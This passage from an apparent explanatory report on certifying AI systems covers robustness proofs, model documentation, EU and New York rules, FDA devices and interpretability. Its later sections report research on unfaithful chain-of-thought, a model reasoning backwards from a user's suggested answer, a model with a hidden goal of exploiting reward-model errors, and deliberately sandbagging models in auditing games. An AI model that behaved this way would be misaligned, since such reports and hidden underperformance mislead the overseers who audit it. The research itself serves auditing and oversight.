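In practice, the tester must estimate the probabilities by sampling. If 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, she can use the 3/n rule to claim with 95% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99, so p_B is at most 0.01. The method combines this statistical test with a proof, so the guarantee for all nearby photographs also holds with 95% confidence.

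The distance between two photographs is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their colour values. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. A distance of 1.16 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one step out of 255 and invisible. Turning a single pixel from black to white produces a distance of 1.73, which is already more than the guarantee covers, and doing the same to a patch of ten by ten pixels produces a distance of about 17. The guarantee therefore covers faint changes across the whole picture but not conspicuous local ones, such as a sticker on a road sign.

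More noise would increase the radius if p_A stayed the same, but it makes the photographs harder to recognise, so p_A usually falls. The guarantee also covers only the system that takes the vote, so a carmaker that certified that system and then installed the plain network to save time would have no guarantee.

### The specification gap

Every proof so far has covered a property that somebody could write as inequalities. People want the car to recognise pedestrians, but engineers could not specify that property. The specification gap is the difference between the property a verifier can check and the quality people care about. The coffee pot standard has the same gap, although here the check is a mathematical proof.

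The gap is visible even in the ACAS Xu property, where the words and the symbols look as if they match. At the speeds given, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart and at the same height would collide in less than a second. The proof therefore rules out an all-clear in the last moment before a crash, but it doesn't show that following the advice prevents crashes. Katz and colleagues leave that for later work. The symbols also cover less than the words. Headings run from −π to π, so an aircraft flying almost straight at us may have a heading of 3.12 or −3.12, depending on which way it deviates. The inequality ψ ≥ 3.10 includes only 3.12.

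A specification can also be too strict. Thirty-five networks broke the rule that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score, but the researchers eventually decided that this was acceptable. The networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they might give "clear of conflict" a poor score even when the other aircraft was far away. The proof was correct, but people still had to decide whether the network or the rule was wrong.

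For photographs, most proofs concern stability under small changes, because that is the property people know how to state. One set of problems in the 2026 contest covers real movements of a camera in a room, but some are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

In a paper subtitled "Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security", Cullen and colleagues argue mainly that such a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, without showing that the present answer is right. In their extreme example, a classifier ignores the photograph and always favours the same class with probability 0.75. Every photograph still gets a certificate, with a radius of about 0.34 if σ is 0.5. A network that looks for zebra crossings could likewise get a certificate for answering "no pedestrian" when a man is in the middle of the block. The certificate would mean only that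 the network will still miss him if a few pixels change.

Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker can tamper with a photograph and obtain a certificate for the altered version. Certificates may also help the attacker by showing which changes would fail. They therefore want only trusted people to see the certificates, and they worry that companies will skip other precautions because of the word "guaranteed".

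Their criticism applies most strongly when a system is in use and nobody knows the right answer. In a laboratory, people have labeled the photographs, so researchers can count only those for which the system's answer is both correct and provably stable, as the 66.0% figure above does. Such a figure is evidence about resistance to tampering. Like a test result, it gives no evidence about photographs unlike those in the collection.

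Some researchers try to close the gap by using a second network to define the property. In one contest problem, a network draws a road with a vehicle at a requested distance, and another network estimates the distance from the drawing. The verifier then tries to prove that the estimate is always close to the requested distance. This covers a much more meaningful range of pictures than changing pixels does. But the proof covers only what the first network can draw, so if that network never draws a vehicle lying on its side, the proof doesn't cover one. People also can no longer read the standard, because part of it is a learned network.

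Honesty is even harder to verify. The contest's closest attempt concerns whether a chatbot recognises that a user is asking if it is human, a question that European law requires it to answer truthfully. Its designers took sentences asking this, produced rewordings of each, and used a language model to turn every sentence into 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around each group of rewordings, and verifiers had to prove that a small network with 128 hidden units classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, rewordings that fall outside the box, or whether the chatbot then answers honestly.

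### When understanding shortens a proof

Proving facts about a network without understanding how it works takes much more computation as the network grows, and there is some evidence that understanding can reduce the computation needed. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues, studied 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number from a short list. The aim was to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible lists.

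The simplest proof runs the model on every list. If a list has four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes about 17 million runs, and each extra number multiplies the total by 64. A researcher who knows how the model works can avoid checking every list. These models attend most strongly to the largest number and copy it to the output, so a proof can use the weights to bound how strongly attention favours larger numbers and how reliably the copying works.

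Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more faithful account of its workings gave a tighter bound on its accuracy. The main obstacle was noise in the weights that followed no pattern they could describe. A short proof has to assume the worst about each piece of noise, and these worst cases add up to a weak guarantee.

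This partly supports the sceptic. ACAS Xu shows that a proof doesn't require understanding, but without understanding, a proof about a large model may take too much computation. Proofs can also test whether someone understands a model, because a false account of its workings will not yield a short proof with a tight bound. So far the evidence comes from toy models, and "the largest number in the list" has no specification gap.

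### Whether a certificate of alignment is impossible

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that some certificates are out of reach in principle. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and it combines known results into a claim about any procedure that checks whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended. No such procedure, it claims, can have all of these properties over an unlimited range of inputs:

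- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned one.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system, which excludes exponential growth.

One half of the argument assumes that the systems include networks complex enough to encode hard problems. It then uses the NP-completeness result and the standard but unproven belief that such problems have no fast general solution. For systems that can carry out any computation, it uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide every case, even with unlimited time. Agarwal acknowledges that this stronger result doesn't apply to the language models people use, because they have a fixed limit on input length and finite numerical precision.

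The other half assumes that for any finite set of inputs, two systems exist that behave identically on all of them although only one is aligned. A fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs, so it must give both systems the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

That argument is sound for behavioural testing but doesn't extend to every verifier, because its proof assumes that the verifier learns about a system only by trying inputs. Agarwal's example is a system that takes a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A tester who tries only a few numbers may fail to distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06. But anyone who can read the threshold, the system's only parameter, can tell immediately whether the system is aligned. Reluplex likewise uses a network's weights to prove, in finite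 time, properties that cover infinitely many inputs.

The half based on NP-completeness holds, but it concerns the hardest networks. It doesn't show that the particular network a certifier is checking is hard to verify, and developers can choose networks that are easier to verify. A certifier can also use an incomplete verifier. If the verifier never passes a network that breaks the property, a pass is conclusive evidence of the property, even if the verifier often gives up on good networks. In the odds formula, P(pass | unacceptable) is then zero, as long as "unacceptable" means only breaking the property. The drawback is for developers whose good networks get no certificate.

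Agarwal's own experiment is weaker evidence against verification than it appears. The task was to prove that a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs keeps its output above 0.5 throughout a square. A fast method that only computes bounds could prove this for up to 49% of the square and gave no answer for larger parts. But the ReLUs in a network like this one divide the square along 32 straight lines into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear within each piece, so a verifier that splits the region could check them all.

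The specification gap is a bigger obstacle than either theorem. The argument rests on the assumption that someone has defined alignment mathematically. Without such a definition, even a perfect and instant verifier could not certify honesty.

Agarwal accepts that the impossibility result does not apply to bounded domains. Sound proofs are possible for embedded controllers, small parts of larger systems and classifiers with a limited range of inputs, if the certificate covers only the bounded domain. Ensuring that this domain matches the conditions of use may then be harder than the proof. For ACAS Xu this is manageable, because a few lines of ordinary code can check whether the network's five inputs lie within their limits. But a car's camera will almost never record an image in which every pixel is within a few intensity levels of the same pixel in a verified image.

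## Documentation, management systems and legal conformity

Many certifiers of learned systems read the developer's records of where the data came from, which tests the developer ran and who approved the results, but don't test the network themselves. Few prove anything about it. In documentary certification, the certifier checks that these records exist, cover what the standard requires and agree with one another. This costs far less than 3 million clean trials, and it can be done for any system, however opaque. But a developer can keep excellent records of a bad network, so the certificate's value depends on how often bad systems also have poor records.

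### Model cards and datasheets

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the best-known format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model so that buyers and regulators can compare it with others. The paper includes example cards for a smile detector and a model that detects toxic comments.

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the card's nine sections. For the pedestrian network, the first would give its version and whom to contact, and the second would state its intended use, such as city streets in daylight. The "factors" section would list conditions that might affect performance, such as rain or a pedestrian's age. The next four would cover the metrics, the test data, the training data and the scores for each factor. The last two would cover ethical considerations and caveats.

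Separate scores for each factor are more informative than a single overall score. If one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a network could miss half of all wheelchair users and lose only half a percentage point on its overall score. Separate scores would reveal this, but only if the developer had thought to list wheelchair use as a factor.

Datasheets do a similar job for data. According to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), they record a dataset's characteristics, how people collected and processed it, and what it is for. These details can expose a shortcut before anyone runs the network. A datasheet for the COVID-19 X-rays, for example, would have shown which hospitals the images came from, and a reader could have guessed that a network might learn to recognise the hospital.

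In practice, model cards often contain much less than the proposal called for. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found them unevenly informative. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 cards from the same site. More than 90% described the model's architecture, its metrics and the computing power it needed, but only about 60% named uses for which the model was unsuitable, and more than 80% did not mention interpretability. Developers mostly document what they already know rather than doing extra work to find out more.

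These studies measure whether a section is present and how detailed it is, but not whether it is accurate. Checking accuracy would require someone to obtain the model and repeat the developer's tests. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) mentions a proposal to add computational tests to documentation, which would let readers do some of this checking themselves. Checking becomes more important when language models write model cards, which is the paper's subject. A full card used to suggest that someone had taken trouble over it, but it will be weaker evidence of that once software can fill in every section.

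### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard from the first section, checks the model even less directly, because it applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Management must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its systems' risks and effects on people, run internal audits and correct the problems they find. An annex lists controls, such as recording where data came from. The organisation chooses the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the others.

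For the carmaker, this means having a procedure for setting test criteria and keeping the results. The standard doesn't set the criteria, so one company might require its network to detect 99% of pedestrians and another 90%, and both could get the certificate.

A management certificate also can't be used to distinguish between networks that the same process produced, such as the 50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained. The company would have the same certificate whichever one it installed in the car, so the certificate is no evidence about which one the buyer got (its likelihood ratio is exactly 1). It is better evidence about whether the company would notice a problem and act on it.

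ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. These requirements add to the general rules on impartiality and competence that bodies certifying management systems already had to follow. The new standard should make it harder for a firm with no knowledge of machine learning to sell certificates, but auditors still assess the organisation rather than its machine-learned systems.

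### The technical file in European law

The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it requires a file on each high-risk system. These systems include software for recruitment, credit and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. European Commission's *Annex IV* gives the contents of the file. The provider, usually the developer, must describe:

- what the system is for, which version it is and how it relates to earlier versions
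- how it works in general, the main design choices and the reasons for them
- the training data, including where it came from and how people labeled it
- the tests, with logs and with reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- how accurate the system is overall and for particular groups of people
- foreseeable risks, and the plan for monitoring the system once it is in use.

Much of this resembles a model card and a datasheet, and *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) proposes merging such cards with the EU's requirements. Opacity causes trouble only where the provider must explain "the relevance of the different parameters". A bank could do this for a credit score with a dozen variables, but nobody could do it for each weight in the pedestrian network. A developer would presumably describe the training objective and network type instead.

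Who reads the file depends on the kind of system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the routes:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit, education and most other listed uses | The provider itself (Annex VI) |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
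| Biometrics, if those standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body (Annex VII) |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law for that product requires |

Under Annex VI, the provider checks that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical file and confirms that it developed the system as the file describes. No outsider takes part, so the result is a supplier's declaration in the first section's terms. Most buyers of hiring software will therefore get no third-party certificate under the Act, even though the law classes the software as high-risk.

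A notified body is an independent assessor approved by a national authority. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires it to examine the provider's quality management and the technical file. Where necessary, it can get full access to the training and test data, and it can demand more tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate ones itself, so this route can involve testing the system as well as reviewing documents.

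The assessor can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after trying all other reasonable means and giving reasons. This order makes some sense while assessors can learn more from tests than from weights, though a sceptic might take it as a concession that assessors would learn little from the weights. It will be harder to justify if tools for reading networks improve.

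A notified body's certificate can last up to four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the start. This exemption is practical, but the assessor has to judge from a description how a future version will behave.

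### What "appropriate" accuracy leaves open

Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it. Nobody can check this requirement as it stands. Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 are suitable. It accepts 40 of the suitable applicants and 60 unsuitable ones, so it makes 70 mistakes and is 93% accurate. A tool that rejects everyone makes only 50 mistakes and is 95% accurate, although it finds no suitable applicants.

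A standard therefore has to specify a metric, perhaps the share of suitable applicants that the tool finds. On that metric, the first tool scores 80% and the one that rejects everyone scores zero. The standard must also define "suitable", which might mean that an experienced recruiter would interview the applicant, or that the applicant would still be doing the job well after a year. Under the first definition, a tool can score higher by copying recruiters' prejudices. The second can't be checked for applicants the company turned down.

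If the threshold is 75%, the tool's score of 80% is not enough to show that it passes, because the score is based on only 50 suitable applicants. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so the true figure could easily be 70%. To reduce the margin to 3 points, the tester would need about 680 suitable applicants, or roughly 13,700 applicants in all, and they would have to resemble the people who will actually apply.

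A single standard for all high-risk systems can hardly set one threshold, since finding 80% of suitable job applicants is very different from detecting 80% of faults in a lift. A general standard will more probably set out how providers should choose and justify a threshold. An assessor can check whether the provider followed that procedure, but the provider will still choose the number unless a standard for the particular use sets it.

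### The missing standards

The Act deliberately leaves these decisions to standards. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, traces this approach to 1985, when the EU began to limit such laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards bodies. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof, so public authorities have to show that the system does not comply.

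The presumption is a legal rule, and it can be stronger than the evidence behind it. If a standard's test passes 60% of bad systems, as the lax certifier did, those systems get the same presumption as the good ones.

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for the high-risk standards. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). When that page was updated on 21 October 2026, one harmonised standard was in place and the others were still in development. That standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires such a system. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin of 2 December, still reports no other harmonised standard.

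EN 18286 gives companies a concrete way to organise and document their work, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything". But the standard covers the provider's organisation, and in December 2026 no harmonised standard yet explained what appropriate accuracy means. Without standards to apply, a maker of face-recognition software would have to go to a notified body, while a maker of hiring software could still assess itself.

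The delay in the standards is one reason why the EU has postponed the rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These dates will apply even if the standards are late again. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, which gives companies some reason to sell systems before the rules apply and to avoid major changes afterwards.

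The people who write the standards will settle much of what the law means in practice. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed. Openness matters more for a standard on "appropriate accuracy" than for one on pipe diameters, because choosing an accuracy threshold means deciding how many suitable applicants a company may wrongly reject.

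### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has some experience of what happens once such a law is in force. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit and publish the results. The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

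If an employer's tool selects 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. In American discrimination cases, people often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

An auditor can calculate this without knowing anything about how the tool works, which makes it an attractive requirement for an opaque system. The result depends heavily on which data she uses, however. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules require historical data, which in some circumstances can come from other employers' use of the same tool. Suppose the auditor combines this employer's figures with those of several others:

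| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60, for women |
| Other employers | 540 of 1,800 (30%) | 576 of 1,800 (32%) | 0.94, for men |
| All together | 640 of 2,000 (32%) | 636 of 2,000 (31.8%) | 0.99, for women |

The combined ratio is almost perfect, but a woman applying to this employer would learn nothing from it about her chances there. The rules also leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision, including the recruiter who reads its output. The impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool chooses well, so a tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.

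*Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits measure one kind of bias and cover only race and gender, so a tool could reject every applicant with a disability and still do well. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also raise problems with demographic coverage and data reliability. They know the audits well, but they sell software for carrying them out.

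The bigger problem was that few employers published audits. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. Employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether their software falls under the law, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit means that an employer has no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt or is ignoring the law. The study's term for this situation is null compliance.

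Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That might be because the tools are fair, or because employers with bad results decided that the law didn't apply to them and so didn't publish an audit. A reader can't distinguish these explanations from the published audits alone.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's own department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits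 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The record so far is poor evidence against bias audits themselves, because the city has barely tried to enforce them.

### Medical devices that the FDA has cleared

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much longer record with learned systems. Nearly all AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The procedure doesn't require a trial on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that this lets gaps in the evidence carry over from one device to the next, since a device may resemble an older one that resembled a still older one, without anyone having tested any of them thoroughly. According to the title, only three of the 1,357 devices had been tested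 for whether patients do better.

Equivalence is an especially weak argument for learned systems, because two networks with similar scores on the same images can fail on different patients.

Recalls give some idea of how the devices fared after authorisation. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%). Half of those recalls came within about 1.2 years of the FDA's decision. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices (30%) had a reported clinical study. Earlier research cited in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found reported studies for about half of authorised devices in general. So devices without a reported study seem to be recalled more often.

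*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* investigated this link directly. It matched the FDA's list of AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024 and classified each device by whether its manufacturer had reported a test on existing data, a prospective trial or no validation. It found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, and about 43% of the events came within a year of clearance. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

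This is evidence that missing documents can predict recalls, but it doesn't show that a clinical study would have prevented them. Manufacturers may run studies mainly for certain kinds of device, which may fail more or less often than others. A recall can also result from a physical fault unrelated to the network.

A recall rate of 4.8% does not show that the other 95% of devices work, because the FDA relies heavily on reports of harm, which manufacturers must submit and others may. If a scanner's software misses a small tumour and the radiologist misses it too, nobody may ever connect the patient's later illness with the software. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls* suggests that if a link between weak evidence and later problems is confirmed, new devices should enter the market under controlled conditions, with closer monitoring, until robust evidence supports them.

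### What documents are good for

Documents are useful even if they contain almost nothing about a network's reasoning, partly because they make someone answerable. Under the AI Act, the provider has to sign a declaration that its system meets the requirements, keep the declaration for ten years and assume responsibility for compliance. After an accident, the company can't claim that nobody was in charge of accuracy, because its own file names the people who signed the test reports.

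Requiring documentation also helps assessors find work that developers skipped. A developer who hasn't tested the system on older applicants has to leave a gap in the file, invent a result or run the test. An assessor can see a gap, and inventing a result is fraud, so the requirement pushes developers to run the test, even if nobody understands the network.

A rough calculation shows how much such a check might be worth. In the market where 80 of 100 systems are acceptable, suppose 8 of the 20 bad ones are bad because the developer skipped a required test, while the other 12 have complete files and faults that nobody anticipated. If an assessor rejects the 8 and passes everything else, 80 of the 92 certified systems are acceptable, or 87%. The likelihood ratio of a pass is about 1.7, barely better than the lax certifier's. But the check is cheap, and it may also lead some developers to run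 tests they would otherwise skip, a benefit the ratio doesn't measure.

The third use of documentation is to investigate and fix problems after they occur. The car in the Uber crash had recorded how it classified the woman, so investigators could reconstruct its classifications without understanding why they kept changing. A manufacturer can recall a faulty device only if it knows which version each hospital has, and a researcher who suspects a shortcut in the training data needs a record of where the data came from. A second reader can also catch what the first one missed, as the Comptroller's staff did in New York.

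## Explanations and interpretability as audit evidence

An assessor can learn from a technical file which photographs a carmaker used and how its network scored on them, but not whether the network responds to people or to stripes. According to the sceptic's fourth premise, she can't find this out from the network's internals either. She can try by using software that computes an explanation for each answer, reading what a language model writes about its own reasoning, or studying the activity inside the network.

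### Pictures of what mattered

A saliency map is a picture that highlights the parts of a photograph that seem to have mattered most to a network's answer. Software computes it after the network has answered, so researchers call it a post-hoc explanation. In the simplest version, the software works out how much the network's score S for "pedestrian" would change if each pixel in the photograph x became slightly brighter:

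E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Other methods adjust this calculation to get cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation, for example, works backwards through the network and replaces negative values with zero at each ReLU.

An auditor who sees a map highlight the man in a photograph of a zebra crossing may be wrong to conclude that the network recognises people. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, until nothing the networks had learned was left. A map that explains a trained network should look very different by then. The simple maps above and those from a method called GradCAM did change, but the maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same.

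In another test, networks were trained on pictures with shuffled labels until they had memorised the wrong answers. They could only guess on new pictures, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of each picture.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a network, and found some of them strikingly similar. A man in a photograph has clear edges, so a map that mostly traces edges will highlight him whatever the network responds to. Such a map looks much the same for a good network and a bad one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

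Inspecting the maps more closely doesn't solve this problem. In maps made with a method called integrated gradients, people could still make out the shape of a bird after the researchers had randomised many of the model's layers. But the maps' positive and negative values, which distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it, were now unrelated to the original values.

The later paper *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images used. It tested images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label, so people knew in advance what a correct map would highlight. Guided backpropagation and the simple method both passed this modified test. Nobody knows what the correct map looks like for an ordinary photograph and network.

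An auditor who wants to use saliency maps should first try her method on a network when she already knows what it relies on. She could train one on photographs in which only the stripes predict the label, and check that the map highlights the stripes. Even a reliable map is mainly useful as a clue. If the map of a chest X-ray highlights the letter that marks left or right, she can erase the letter and see whether the diagnosis changes. This behavioural test gives her much better evidence than the map did.

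### What models write about their own reasoning

Language models can explain themselves in words, which would be ideal evidence for a human-legible standard if the explanations were accurate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a clear case of an inaccurate explanation. Researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two routes working in parallel. One estimated the total at about 92, the other established that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

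Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating human-written explanations, but had to learn to add without such help. Other companies' models also seem to add in strange ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by something like turning the hand of a clock.

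The answer of 95 was correct, so a false account of it does little harm. Another of Anthropic's examples is more worrying. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine without a calculator. The user said they had got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine, although the true value is about 0.76. An auditor who checked these steps would find that they led to the user's answer, because the model had worked backwards from it. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model's internal activity matched its written steps.

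Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and researchers have measured how often that working leaves out something that influenced the answer. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model then switches to C, the hint influenced it, and faithful working would mention the hint. When Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download.

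In Young's 41,832 runs, the rate at which models mentioned hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The models were least likely to mention a hint about a previous answer (35.5%).

Many reasoning models produce their working separately from the answer that the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model gave a wrong answer suggested by a hint. In 55.4% of cases, the working mentioned the hint but the visible answer didn't, and in 11.8%, neither mentioned it.

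An auditor needs to know how much she learns when she finds no mention of a hint. If models never mention hints that they ignore, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the share of hint-driven answers with no mention. Models do sometimes mention a hint in order to reject it, so the real ratios are lower than these:

| What the auditor reads | Hint-driven answers with no mention | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
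|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working | 75% | 1.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash's working | 60.3% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's working | 10.1% | 9.9 |
| Only the visible answers of 12 models | 67.2% | 1.5 |
| The visible answers and working of 12 models | 11.8% | 8.5 |

The last two rows suggest that an auditor gains a lot from seeing the working. The figures are rough, because Young counted a mention whenever a text contained certain keywords. For some hints these were words like "source" and "pattern", which could easily appear by chance in thousands of words of working. Some models may also have made the same mistake without the hint. But the gap was just as large for hints that offered improperly obtained information, where the keywords were words like "stolen" and "leaked", which few models would write by accident while answering a science question.

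The choice of method matters for the other rows too. Young reports that three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Following a hint takes no work, so a model can easily do it without writing anything down. On a long task, a model may need to write out its steps to keep track of them, which makes its real reasons harder to leave out. Young cites researchers who argue that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't faithfully reflect the model's computation. Young also cites others who studied internal activity and found that models often settle on an answer early, then keep writing reasoning that doesn't affect it.

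The most troubling result for a certifier is that when Chen and colleagues used training that led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time. A certifier who read that reasoning and found no mention of exploiting hints could raise the odds that the model wasn't doing so by at most 2%. A bad incentive in training may therefore produce both the fault and written reasoning that omits it.

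### Reading the internals

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model computes its outputs from the activity inside it. At any point in the computation, this activity is a list of thousands of numbers, and each number contributes to many concepts. Some researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few entries, or features, from a very large dictionary. They name a feature by reading the texts that activate it, so one that is active in passages about Texas becomes the "Texas" feature.

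Researchers can then test the name they gave a feature by changing its activity. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it answers "Austin". When Anthropic's researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is far better evidence than a picture that looks right, because a mistaken account of how the model works would probably have predicted the wrong change.

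Premise 4 is therefore false if it means that auditors can never read anything inside a network. But what they can read is severely limited. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short and simple prompts, and that some of what it showed might be an artefact of the tools. Understanding one prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take 3,000 hours, well over a year's work for one person.

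An incomplete explanation of a network is also much better for finding a fault than for ruling one out. If an auditor finds a feature for zebra crossings and the network stops detecting pedestrians when she suppresses it, she has strong evidence that the network relies on the crossings to detect pedestrians. If she finds no such feature, the network may still rely on them in a part of the computation that her tools don't capture. To rule that out, she would need a nearly complete explanation of the mechanism, which researchers have only for toy models such as those in the work on compact proofs.

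### Blind auditing games

In Anthropic's case studies, the researchers chose the question and had a good idea of what they might find. An auditor usually doesn't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. Researchers imitate this situation with auditing games, in which one group gives a model a hidden fault and another group has to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in March 2025. Their model had a hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. It had learned about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and it exploited them. Four teams who knew nothing about this had up to three days to investigate. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data discovered the goal, but the fourth, which could only send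 the model messages and read its replies, did not.

The successful teams had white-box access, which is permission to inspect a model's parameters and internal activity. They could also search the training data, which contained descriptions of the supposed errors, so the game doesn't show how much inspecting the internals contributed to their success. Anthropic later reported that its researchers, who by then already knew the hidden goal, had used its tools to find features connected with it. These features were active in ordinary conversations unrelated to reward models, and suppressing them made the model's odd habits less common.

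Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report a much worse outcome in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A team tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. It classified one model correctly when it had access to the models' internal activity, and two when it could also train them.

Auditing games with human teams are expensive, and people who know the answer can't play again. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore had AI agents do the auditing, including on the model from Marks's game. Researchers can then repeat an audit many times while changing only the tools.

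### AuditBench

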